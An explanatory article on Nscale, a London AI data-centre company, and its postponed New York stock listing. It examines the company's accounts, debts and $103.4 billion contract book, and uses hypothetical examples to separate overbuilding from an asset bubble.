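# Nscale's planned stock market listing and the debate over an AI infrastructure bubble

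## AI data-centre companies, share listings and the question of overbuilding

Companies that train and run large AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the leading models, rent much of this computing power. Some comes from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A growing share comes from neoclouds, whose main business is renting out computing power for AI. Neoclouds are young companies that must spend heavily before they earn anything, and several have turned to the stock market to raise money.

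Investors and economists disagree about whether the AI data centres being built will pay for themselves. Nscale, a London neocloud, has become a test case. It filed in September 2026 to list its shares in New York, but by early December it had reportedly put the listing off to 2027. Its revenue is growing very fast but is far smaller than its losses, and most of the capacity it has promised customers does not exist yet.

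### How a neocloud earns its money

In the simplest arrangement, a neocloud's customer rents a block of servers for several years and runs its own software on them remotely. Many neoclouds also offer other services. In a March funding announcement, Nscale (2026) described offerings ranging from GPUs and networking to data services and "orchestration" software, which spreads a large job across many machines.

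The industry measures capacity in chips or in megawatts of electrical power. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, put the first stage of a site Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex, at 23,040 Nvidia GPUs and 50 megawatts. That is a little over two kilowatts per chip, about as much as an electric kettle running continuously.

A neocloud usually begins with a large customer that has signed a contract, or at least agreed in outline, so that it can show investors and lenders where future rent will come from. It then borrows, orders chips, secures a site and a power supply, and builds. It need not own the building; four of Nscale's are shared with other organisations, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The customer starts to pay rent only when the chips are running, and the neocloud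 uses that rent to repay its lenders. Many of these agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it.

In July 2025 Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, announced a data centre in Norway with OpenAI as the main customer. Two months later Aker led a $1.1 billion investment in Nscale. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land, including the land for the data centre, and received 9.3% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

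The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reports that years can pass between a neocloud signing a contract and collecting rent. It says about 25,000 Nscale chips were running at the time of the filing, compared with hundreds of thousands under contract. The neocloud carries most of the risk during the wait. If the building runs late or over budget, the neocloud must still repay its loan on schedule, and the customer may have the right to leave.

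### Why fast growth and large losses go together

Suppose a hypothetical neocloud builds identical halls of chips, each costing $1 billion. For each hall, it borrows $800 million at 10% interest and raises $200 million from shareholders. Building takes a year, during which the hall earns nothing and costs $60 million in site rent, staff and interest. The hall then runs for five years, after which the chips are worth nothing.

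A customer pays $350 million a year for a running hall. Electricity and staff cost $60 million a year. Depreciation, which spreads the price of the chips over their working life, adds $200 million a year. Interest is $80 million in the first year and falls by $16 million each year as the company repays the loan in equal parts. The hall makes a profit of $10 million in its first year of operation and $26 million in its second. Over its whole life, after subtracting the cost of the building year, it makes $150 million.

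Now let the company grow quickly for three years and then stop building.

| Year | Halls running | Halls under construction | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $0 | –$60 million |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | $350 million | –$170 million |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | $1,400 million | –$424 million |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | $4,200 million | +$200 million |

Between the second year and the third, revenue quadruples and the loss more than doubles, although every hall in the table will make money over its life. The loss comes from the halls under construction and disappears in the year the company stops adding more. In the third year the company also needs nearly $1.9 billion from shareholders, on top of $6.4 billion in new loans, because its four running halls produce far too little cash to pay for eight more.

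Suppose instead that the customers signed for three years rather than five, and that the going rent had dropped by 40%, to $210 million, at renewal. Each hall would then lose $130 million over its life. The table would still show the same figures, including the profit in the fourth year, because the first contract does not expire until the end of that year. Someone reading only the accounts could not tell apart the two companies, which differ in how long their contracts last compared with the chips and in what computing power will rent for when those contracts end.

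Nscale's accounts show the same general pattern in a more extreme form. Deutscher reports revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion for the first half of 2026. These figures alone do not establish whether Nscale is a bad business or a good one in its early years.

### What a listing involves

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. For a neocloud, the money raised in the sale may be the smaller benefit. People close to Nscale told reporters that a listing would also give it more ways to borrow, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Deutscher cites reports that Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion in its IPO, while Eastmoney puts the cost of its data centre for Anthropic alone at $30 billion or more.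 Lenders would have to supply much of the rest, and they generally lend more readily to a company that publishes its accounts every quarter and has more shareholders' money to absorb losses before lenders do.

Before selling shares in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. In the main part, the prospectus, the company must describe its business, its dependence on any major customer, its debts, its plans for the money raised and the risks to investors. It must also include audited accounts and disclose its largest shareholders and its dealings with insiders. The company attaches its most important contracts to the filing, though it may black out some commercial terms. Investors can sue over false statements or serious omissions, which makes a prospectus more reliable than a press release. The SEC's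 staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the shares are worth buying, and auditors cannot verify how much rent a data centre will earn in future years.

A company can first submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially and revise it in response to staff comments, without competitors or the press seeing it. Its accounts stay private if it drops the plan, but to go ahead it must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it begins its formal presentations to investors. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially and then announced that it had. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

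The filing records of two unrelated companies show the usual order of steps in an IPO. The *sec filings* of BETA Technologies, an American maker of electric aircraft, list a first draft on 14 July 2025, two revised drafts, and the public S-1 on 29 September, eleven weeks after the first draft. Alliance Laundry's *all sec filings* shows the later steps. The company, which makes commercial washing machines, filed publicly on 12 September 2025, amended the document twice, and on 30 September received the notice of effectiveness, which permits the sale to go ahead. Eighteen days is quick, and a company that has filed publicly can still wait for months or withdraw.

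Nscale's September filing was public, although Wheatley calls it confidential. Outsiders can therefore read the company's accounts and contract terms even though it has sold no shares to the public.

### Nscale and the listings around it

Nscale was founded in 2024, according to *Nscale*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. It grew out of Arkon Energy, an Australian cryptocurrency miner, which ran computers to earn newly issued digital coins. Cryptocurrency mining and AI data centres both depend on cheap electricity and large halls of machines. Josh Payne founded Nscale and runs it. In March 2026 private investors put in $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, and by September the company was reportedly aiming for as much as $35 billion.

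The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls Nscale "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race", but says it is growing rapidly and has a large backlog of contracted revenue it has not yet earned. In *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*, Koopman (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it chose New York over London because the United States has more capital and more investors who know AI infrastructure. The same person said Nscale's headquarters and parent company would stay in Britain.

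The listings that bear most on Nscale's came within two years:

- **March 2025:** CoreWeave, an American neocloud, lists its shares.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI are both at the confidential stage. OpenAI announces its submission on 8 June.
- **18 September 2026:** Nscale (2026) announces that it has filed its Form S-1. It plans to trade on the New York Stock Exchange as NSCL, but has yet to set a price range or a number of shares, as Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* notes.
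- **10 November 2026:** *The Telegraph* reports that Nscale's executives are considering a delay. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) passes the story on without being able to confirm it.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares.
- **3 December 2026:** News reports describe the listing as postponed to 2027. Eastmoney gives March as the likeliest month, with the date still open.

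Cerebras, an American company that designs its own AI chips, also listed in 2026.

### Overbuilding and bubbles

People often use "AI bubble" for two different problems. One is overbuilding, where companies build more physical capacity than customers will use at prices that repay its cost. The other is an asset bubble, where the prices of assets such as shares are well above what realistic future cash flows would justify.

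Each of the invented neocloud's halls costs $1.6 billion over its life, counting construction, running costs and interest, so it needs an average rent of $320 million a year to break even. If so many companies build halls that the going rent settles at $250 million a year, the industry has overbuilt, even if every chip is busy around the clock. Overbuilding can leave halls empty, but it can also leave them full and losing money, which looks like success from outside.

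A bubble can form even without overbuilding. Suppose all twelve halls stay full at $350 million a year and produce about $4.9 billion in cash for shareholders over their lives, after loan payments. If investors value the company at $20 billion, they are paying mostly for halls it has not yet planned. If those halls are never built, the investors lose heavily, even though customers wanted everything the company did build.

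Overbuilding can also happen without a bubble. A hyperscaler may use profits from its other businesses to build too much while investors value its shares realistically. Or investors may expect a glut and mark down neocloud shares before the surplus data centres open. Valuations can also change without any change in capacity. Investors reportedly suggested a value for Nscale of little more than half what its managers had hoped for, but that gap alone does not show whether there are too many data centres.

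Overvaluation and overbuilding tend to feed each other. High share prices let companies raise money cheaply and build more, and a glut then cuts the cash flows that investors were counting on. Demand may eventually catch up with surplus capacity, and buildings and grid connections can still be used when it does. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a neocloud that is right about demand but builds three years too early may still fail.

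### What each reading predicts

The optimistic reading is that customers will keep paying enough for AI computing to cover the cost of the capacity now under construction. Nscale made a strong version of this claim in its March announcement, saying that the limit on the market's growth "is not demand, but the ability to deploy capacity". Nscale sells capacity, so it has an interest in this view, but the claim can still be tested because the two readings lead to different expectations.

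| Evidence | If companies are overbuilding | If demand is durable |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Customers renew for shorter terms, less capacity or lower rent | Customers renew early and for long terms, and new kinds of customer sign up |
| Rental prices | Rents fall faster than the ageing of the chips can explain, even for the newest models | Rents hold or rise, and older chips still find customers |
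| Borrowing costs | Lenders demand a growing premium over government bonds, above all from neoclouds with weak customers | The premium shrinks as sites open and rent repays the loans |
| Cancellations | Customers drop capacity that is ready or on schedule, and do not replace it | Customers drop late or unpowered sites, and rent the same amount elsewhere |

New contracts are weak evidence against overbuilding. Many are to be expected at this stage whether or not companies are overbuilding, because customers who overestimate their needs sign as eagerly as those who judge them correctly. Renewals are better evidence, but there will be few until the first long contracts expire. Rental prices respond sooner, but the rent for any given chip normally falls once a faster one arrives, so only a fall larger than that is evidence of a glut.

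Borrowing costs reflect lenders' expectations, which can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The yield on a neocloud's bonds, meaning the annual return at their current price, may also rise because interest rates are going up everywhere or because too many companies are trying to borrow at once. Even a premium specific to one company may reflect doubts about whether it can finish a building on time, rather than about demand for the computing capacity inside.

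In October 2026, shortly before Nscale's planned IPO, Microsoft ended its agreement to rent capacity at Loughton. Wheatley, drawing on *The Telegraph*, reports that construction had already slipped repeatedly and that grid officials had told Nscale the site could not have enough power until the 2030s. Nscale said its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected. A customer that needs chips in 2027 has to leave such a site however strong its demand, so the cancellation fits the claim that electricity and construction are the real limits. It is still bad news for Nscale, because a neocloud that cannot deliver capacity can fail even in a thriving market.

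The stated reason for a cancellation may not be the real one, however. Contracts often let a customer leave when the supplier is late. Anthropic can end its agreement with Nscale if the financing falls through or the site does not open on time, according to Eastmoney. A customer that had ordered too much capacity could use such a clause to leave and blame the delay. Whether the customer then rents the same amount of computing power from another supplier is better evidence of whether it still needs the capacity.

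## Nscale's accounts

Nscale's prospectus of 18 September 2026 contains accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the accounting firm KPMG audited, and interim results for the first half of 2026. An amended version, filed on 12 November, adds estimates for the nine months to the end of September. Nscale had not finished closing its books for that period and warned that the final figures could change materially, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). KPMG had not audited the estimates or reviewed them, which is a lighter check.

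Nscale was a small business in its audited years. Its revenue rose 73%, from $19.1 million in 2024 to $33.0 million in 2025, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Almost all the growth that now interests investors came after the last audit. Companies going public may include unaudited interim figures, so this is no sign of wrongdoing, but it means the most striking figures have had the least outside scrutiny.

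| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 million | $307.5 million |
| Operating loss | $67.6 million | $837.5 million |
| Further losses below the operating line | $365.7 million | $854.4 million |
| Net loss | $433.3 million | $1,691.9 million |

The operating loss is the loss from running the business. The net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

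### Where the revenue growth came from

Nscale's revenue rose from $10.4 million in the first half of 2025 to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. This 1,252% growth mostly reflects how little Nscale earned in early 2025. The increase was $130 million, less than the $175 million that a single hall of the invented neocloud earns in six months. A company that opens its first large sites will report growth like this whether or not the sites ever earn back their cost. To grow as fast again, Nscale would need revenue of about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2027.

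Quarterly figures are more useful. Subtracting one published total from another gives the figures for three quarters, and the half-year totals give quarterly averages for the rest.

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025, average per quarter | $5.2 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $10.9 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $11.7 million |
| First half of 2026, average per quarter | $70.3 million |
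| Third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $166.9 million |

Revenue barely moved in late 2025 and then jumped. Nscale attributed much of the first-half increase to GPUs at sites in Portugal and Norway that began operating during those six months, EconoTimes reports. The growth therefore came mainly from new capacity rather than from existing customers spending more or from rising rents. Part of the further rise in the third quarter may have required no new chips, because a site that opens in May earns two months' rent in the second quarter and three in the third.

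The nine-month total is easy to mistake for third-quarter revenue. Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026), a data page that collects headlines about the company, summarises one news story as reporting third-quarter revenue of $307.5 million. If that were correct, Nscale's revenue in those three months would have been more than twice its revenue in the previous six.

### One customer with half the revenue

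Nscale's largest customer supplied 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. In 2025 the largest customer, which may not have been the same one, supplied 73%, or about $24 million. Revenue from all other customers rose from about $9 million in all of 2025 to about $67 million in the first half of 2026, so Nscale has found other companies willing to pay.

Losing a customer that provides half its revenue would be dangerous for any company, and more so for a neocloud, which would still have to pay its loans and site rents. Take-or-pay contracts reduce this risk while they last, because the customer must pay even if it uses less capacity. The main remaining risks for Nscale are that the customer could run short of money, have grounds to terminate, or decline to renew.

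Revenue growth is also weaker evidence of demand when it depends on a few customers. If one company accounts for half the revenue, much of the growth reflects that company's forecast of its own needs, which may be wrong. A hundred unrelated businesses that each rent more computing power are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

The fall from 73% to 52% may not last. According to Rijo's figures, Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion in contracts that Nscale reported in September. As the big sites open, Nscale will probably depend on these two customers for most of its income.

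### The operating loss

Nscale's direct costs have grown faster than its revenue. Its cost of revenue, which is the cost of providing its service excluding depreciation, rose from $7.8 million in the first half of 2025 to $189.6 million in the first half of 2026. Nscale spent about $1.35 on these costs for each dollar of revenue, compared with 75 cents a year earlier and 67 cents in 2024.

A full data centre's accounts should look different. The invented neocloud spends 17 cents of each dollar of rent it collects on electricity and staff. The gap most likely arises because Nscale pays for space and power before the chips inside bring in revenue. It rents some of its space from other companies. In December 2025 it signed a ten-year agreement worth about $865 million, or about $86.5 million a year on average, for 40 megawatts at a North Carolina site belonging to WhiteFiber, an American data-centre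 company. Rent can fall due well before the tenant's customers begin to pay.

If early costs are the explanation, direct costs should fall well below revenue as the sites fill up. If direct costs still exceed revenue after the Portuguese and Norwegian sites have run at full capacity for a year, the problem is the rents or the running costs, and further growth will not fix it.

The full operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million. Adding revenue to that loss gives operating costs of about $1,145 million, up from $89 million a year earlier. Costs grew 12.9-fold while revenue grew 14.4-fold, so Nscale spent $3.72 per dollar of revenue, down from $4.17, a slight improvement for a company that had grown so much.

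Construction on a very large scale could produce such a loss. The invented neocloud would need more than 17 halls under construction for each one running to lose as much, before interest, relative to its revenue. Deutscher counts five Nscale facilities in operation and 11 more projects in progress. The new sites are much larger than the old ones, which narrows the gap, but other costs must matter too. Product and technology spending rose from $7.9 million to $51.3 million between the two half-years. Depreciation and share awards to staff probably also contributed, and neither uses cash in the period when it is recorded.

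### The other half of the net loss

Just over half of the nine-month net loss, $854.4 million, arose below the operating line. Interest probably explains little of this, because Nscale had hardly begun to borrow, although neoclouds generally borrow heavily. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's total debt was $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026.

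Nscale's first-half net loss was $1,020.1 million, while its operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million. Unless Nscale made an operating profit in the third quarter, charges below the operating line came to at least $183 million in the first half, more than its total debt to lenders in June. Such charges made up a larger share of the loss in 2025, accounting for 84% of the nine-month net loss.

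Debt rose to $5.5 billion by the end of September. Even if Nscale had owed that amount for the entire third quarter at a 10% annual rate, the interest would have been about $140 million. Loan interest can therefore account for less than a fifth of the $854.4 million.

A more likely cause is the revaluation of instruments that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 million through a note that the lender can swap for a fixed number of shares, worth $100 million at the time. If the company's value then doubles, those shares are worth $200 million. Under common accounting treatments, the company must record the extra $100 million as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

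Nscale used instruments of this type while its valuation was rising steeply. In autumn 2025 it raised $433 million through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, under which investors pay at once and receive shares later, usually on terms tied to the next funding round. In September 2026 it issued convertible notes. EconoTimes does not break down the charges in its account of the estimates, so revaluation is an inference. Currency losses, interest on leases or the cost of replacing old loans could also have contributed.

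If the inference is right, some $700 million of the $1.69 billion net loss used no cash, in addition to the non-cash depreciation and share awards in the operating loss. But when the investors convert, they receive a larger part of the company for the money they put in, so the existing shareholders own less of it.

Losses of this kind are also a poor measure of business health, because they grow when investors value the company more highly and turn into gains when its value falls. A neocloud whose prospects had just worsened could report a smaller net loss, or even a profit, because its notes had lost value. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to whether Nscale's data centres are profitable than the $1.02 billion first-half loss reported in headlines.

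### Cash and debt

Nscale's debt rose 40-fold in three months, from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.52 billion at the end of September. The company had arranged much of the borrowing earlier. In February, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs, to pay for chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain. At the end of August, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion more for sites in Texas and North Carolina. Both loans had received investment-grade ratings, which mean that an agency considers default fairly unlikely. These ratings apply to the individual loans, whose lenders have a claim on particular assets, and not to Nscale as a whole.

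All of these are delayed-draw loans, in which the lender commits to a maximum and the borrower takes the money in stages, typically as chips arrive. Nscale could therefore have more than $1 billion of agreed credit in June and owe almost nothing. It also borrowed through the convertible notes, the first $2.36 billion of which closed in late September. If Nscale counts the notes in total debt at face value, other borrowing supplied about $3 billion of the quarter's increase.

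Nscale held $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September. It had raised about $2 billion from shareholders in March, and its debt had grown by $5.4 billion since the start of the year. If all of that arrived as cash, Nscale spent or set aside about $3.9 billion in nine months, plus whatever cash it held at the start of the year. The operating loss can account for little more than a fifth of the $3.9 billion. Most of the rest presumably went on chips, buildings, deposits and acquisitions.

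The 2026 losses leave out much of the spending on chips and buildings, which enters the accounts gradually as depreciation. If $3 billion of the money bought chips with a working life of five years, depreciation on them would be $600 million a year once they were all running. Interest at 8% on the September debt would add about $440 million a year. By comparison, third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $668 million.

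Nscale can close that gap only if the new chips start generating revenue on time. Until they do, its existing sites must support the debt it took on for future ones. The interest bill would shrink if the convertible notes became shares, but that conversion depends largely on the IPO.

The cash would also cover less than an eighth of the $30 billion or more that the Anthropic data centre alone requires. Nscale has also agreed to buy Anyscale, an American company whose software spreads AI work across thousands of GPUs, for a reported $1.65 billion. Nscale warned in the November amendment that it would have to raise more money to keep operating and expanding, Dina reports. Prospectuses routinely contain such warnings, but Nscale's business plan depends on raising more capital, and postponing the IPO removes up to $3 billion of the money it had hoped to raise.

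### From $3 billion to $35 billion

Nscale announced a $1.1 billion Series B funding round in September 2025 and called it the largest Series B in European history. The $433 million SAFE followed within days, and Nscale named the chipmaker Nvidia, the computer maker Dell and the network-equipment maker Nokia among its investors. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026) puts the combined total at more than $1.5 billion.

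| Date | Event | Value placed on Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series B, $1.1 billion | about $3.1 billion, as implied by Aker's purchase |
| Autumn 2025 | SAFE, $433 million | left to a later round |
| March 2026 | Series C, $2 billion | $14.6 billion |
| September 2026 | Convertible notes, $3.36 billion, including $1 billion due from Nvidia in November | depends on the IPO price |
| September–November 2026 | Reported IPO targets | about $30 billion to $35 billion |
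| October 2026 | Range that investors reportedly pressed for | $16 billion to $19 billion |

The first valuation, about $3.1 billion, is an estimate based on the price Aker paid for its 9.3% stake. Aker paid partly in land, and the two sides had to agree on its value between themselves.

By March, Nscale's valuation had nearly quintupled in less than six months. Revenue was $11.7 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, far too little to justify the increase by itself. Investors were paying for signed contracts and the prospect of more.

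The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) described early talks on the convertible notes. The American hedge fund Third Point would lead one part and Nvidia would supply the other. The news site Forkast reported that the notes would convert at a discount of at least 10% to the IPO price, with the conversion valuation capped at $30 billion. With a 10% discount, $100 of notes would buy about $111 of shares at the IPO price. With the cap, noteholders would pay as if the company were worth $30 billion even if the IPO valued it at $35 billion.

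The terms of the notes do not support Forkast's conclusion that Nscale had "effectively doubled its implied valuation in six months". The cap is the most that noteholders would have to pay for shares, and nobody has yet bought any at that price. The discount gives noteholders a good chance of a profit even if the IPO price is far below the cap. If the IPO never happens, they are still lenders, and their claim ranks ahead of the shareholders'. An investor who doubted that Nscale was worth $20 billion could therefore reasonably have bought the notes.

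The March round provides the last firm valuation, because investors bought a stake at a definite price. The valuation range that investors reportedly wanted in October is 10% to 30% higher, and a $35 billion listing would have been 140% higher.

Stock Analysis calculates a price-to-sales ratio of 103.8 for Nscale by dividing the March valuation by only six months of revenue. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives an estimate of annual sales. The March valuation is about 22 times that estimate, the midpoint of the investors' range is about 26 times, and $35 billion is about 52 times. Even the lowest multiple makes sense only if revenue grows enormously. The dispute between Nscale and its prospective shareholders is largely about how much of the contracted capacity Nscale will finish, when, and at what profit.

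### What the revenue reveals about demand

Outside customers paid for the capacity that Nscale finished. If the roughly 25,000 chips that Nscale was running in September ran throughout the third quarter and produced all of that quarter's revenue, they earned an average of about $3 an hour each. The revenue does not show how heavily the chips were used, because customers with take-or-pay contracts owe the rent whether or not they use them.

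The revenue is also recent. Most of it comes from sites that have operated for less than a year, under contracts that customers signed before the chips were running, so it reflects what those customers expected to need. Forkast puts the average length of Nscale's contracted revenue at 5.7 years. At that length, a site that opened in spring 2026 would reach its first renewal around the start of 2032. Until then, revenue can keep growing as new sites open, even if customers at the older ones regret their contracts.

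It is also hard to infer weak demand from Nscale's losses, because a company building this fast would lose money even if every site had customers waiting. A late power connection would increase the loss much as a missing customer would.

Future accounts could reveal trouble well before the contracts expire. Customers who no longer need the capacity, or cannot afford it, may pay late or negotiate lower rents. Unpaid bills would then rise, or revenue would fall at sites that are already full. Nscale might also have to write down its chips, recording a loss because it no longer expects them to earn back their cost, or depreciate them over a shorter period. Because managers have considerable discretion over both decisions, a write-down would be strong evidence of a problem, and its absence only weak reassurance.

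## Nscale's contracts and the data centres still to be built

In its September prospectus, Nscale reported a total contract value of $103.4 billion as of 31 August 2026. This is what customers would pay over the life of signed contracts if both sides performed in full. The figure is more than 300 times Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it depends on unfinished data centres, and Nscale has not yet financed the one needed for its largest contract.

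### What the total contains

Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the total value of Nscale's contracts. Microsoft's agreements, signed since late 2025, are worth about $43.8 billion and run to 2033, according to 李's article *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic's are worth up to $44.6 billion. All other customers account for about $15 billion.

Nscale divides the total into "active" contracts, apparently those under which it already supplies computing power, and contracts it has signed but not yet started to fulfil. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) gives the split for the end of 2025 and for August, and Dina gives it for the amended prospectus of 12 November.

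| Date | Active | Active and contracted | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The active part of Nscale's contracts more than doubled in the ten weeks to mid-November, so Nscale is opening capacity. The part yet to start fell slightly over the same period, from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion.

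Nscale's installed capacity is similarly small compared with its contracts. The company reported 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity in August. Deutscher reports 461,000 active and contracted GPUs, compared with 25,000 installed, or about 5% of that total. If each installed GPU draws as much power as Nscale planned for Loughton, together they use around 55 megawatts, or 4% of the 1.37 gigawatts.

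The prospectus also mentions 10 gigawatts of "potential" power capacity, which Nscale might build at sites it owns or controls for the long term. Customers have signed contracts for about a seventh of that capacity.

Total contract value differs from backlog, which is contracted revenue not yet earned. A five-year contract for one of the invented neocloud's halls, at $350 million a year, has a total value of $1.75 billion. After two years the backlog is $1.05 billion, but the total contract value is still $1.75 billion as long as the company counts the contract. For Nscale the difference is tiny, because its total revenue since the start of 2024 is less than 0.4% of $103.4 billion.

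The more important difference is that no accounting rule defines total contract value. Companies must report their remaining performance obligations, which are revenue from enforceable contracts for services they have not yet delivered, and accounting rules limit how much uncertain revenue they may include. Nscale counts a deal in full when the customer signs, The Next Web reports, even if the chips will not run for years. Its total includes the Anthropic agreements at "up to" $44.6 billion, the most Anthropic would pay. Shortly before the prospectus came out, The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* pointed out that Nscale had not said how much of the total depended on construction milestones or other conditions. Comparing Nscale's total with another neocloud's backlog can therefore make Nscale look stronger than it is, even if both companies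 report honestly.

### From $51 billion to $103.4 billion

Nscale's reported contract total rose from $51 billion in early August 2026 to $103 billion four weeks later. Anthropic's contract accounted for 85% of the increase, and smaller deals made up the remaining $8 billion or so.

If Microsoft's contracts did not change in August, the amount owed by customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic roughly doubled, from about $7 billion to $15 billion. Figure AI, an American developer of humanoid robots, probably accounts for much of that. It agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs the day before Nscale announced the Anthropic contract, and Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal, according to Deutscher. Figure is a young company and a riskier customer than Microsoft, but its contract counts toward the total in the same way.

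The doubling thus reflects one large customer's decision about one site. It is good evidence that Anthropic expected in August to need far more computing power, but weak evidence on whether demand is spreading to other kinds of customer, which would make a glut less likely.

Nscale seems to have left letters of intent out of the total. Microsoft signed one in March for 1.35 gigawatts at the West Virginia site that Anthropic later took. When the total was $51 billion, Nscale reported only 831 megawatts, too little to include Microsoft's letter. Excluding such letters is to Nscale's credit, because they usually leave both sides free to withdraw. Investors may have been less careful. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* attributed much of the $14.6 billion valuation in March to a development "pipeline" of more than 1.3 gigawatts.

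### What the contracts would bring in each year

Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average. Dividing $103.4 billion by 5.7 gives about $18.1 billion a year, which is 27 times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. Nscale gave investors the same $18.1 billion figure and an adjusted profit of about $13.6 billion, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The company called the numbers illustrative, and they are based on the assumption that every contract runs as written.

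Revenue from these contracts may never reach $18.1 billion in a single year, because all of them would have to run at full capacity at once and their start dates are years apart. Capacity for Microsoft in Portugal was due to start in early 2026, while the Anthropic site may not open until 2028. If any early contract ends before the last site opens, annual revenue will peak below $18.1 billion.

The estimate also implies that each chip would earn more. If 461,000 GPUs run all year, $18.1 billion comes to about $4.50 per chip per hour, while Nscale's installed chips seem to earn roughly $3 now. The difference is probably because the contracted chips are newer. At the $51 billion stage, 194,000 of about 289,000 active or contracted chips were to be Vera Rubin GPUs, a new Nvidia generation that can do more work and costs more to buy.

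Nscale is far behind one forecast of its revenue. In March, The Information reported on documents prepared by the investment bank Goldman Sachs for Nscale's fundraising, which projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming that Nscale completed its purchase of the West Virginia site. To reach $1.5 billion, Nscale would now need about $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue. The 2027 projection is well above the $18.1 billion a year that all its signed contracts would produce at full capacity.

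Some of that shortfall must come from sites opening late or customers changing their minds, but part of it probably existed from the start. The plan in March was for the West Virginia campus to begin delivering capacity in late 2027, too late to contribute much to that year's revenue. Income forecasts based on Nscale's contracts should allow for delays at least as long as those so far.

### The Anthropic contract

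Anthropic and Nscale signed four agreements on 25 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Together they cover about 460 megawatts for six years at Monarch, a campus Nscale is developing in West Virginia. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* explains that the Norwegian investor Aker first disclosed the contract, to its shareholders, without naming the customer. Reuters then identified Anthropic as the customer.

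The Monarch contract is worth $44.6 billion over six years, or about $7.4 billion a year. That is about $16 million per megawatt each year, compared with an average of about $12 million for Nscale's other contracts if the company's illustrative figures are right. Monarch will use Vera Rubin chips, which probably explains much of the difference.

Anthropic is taking the first of three buildings, about a third of the campus's 1.35-gigawatt first phase. In March, Nscale expected Microsoft to be the tenant and planned to deliver capacity in stages from late 2027. 李 reports that the first two gigawatts should be operating in 2028. On either schedule, Anthropic will pay little or nothing before late 2027, and its six-year contract will run until about 2034.

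Nscale plans to generate all of Monarch's electricity on site. According to a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, gas-fired generators from the American manufacturer Caterpillar will supply power continuously. This avoids the long wait for a grid connection, but Nscale must finish a power station as well as a data centre before it can collect rent.

Another risk is that deliveries of the newest chips could be late, as Nscale warned in the prospectus. Nvidia owns shares in Nscale but has no duty to give it priority when chips are scarce, Dina notes.

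Nscale has not secured the money for the site. In September it had no binding commitments for the financing that the Anthropic contracts require. A week later it announced $3.36 billion of convertible notes but did not say whether any of it was for Monarch. In the November amendment it said the Anthropic campus needed at least $30 billion more. The roughly $3 billion of loans it announced in August show that lenders will finance some of its projects on good terms, but Monarch needs about ten times as much.

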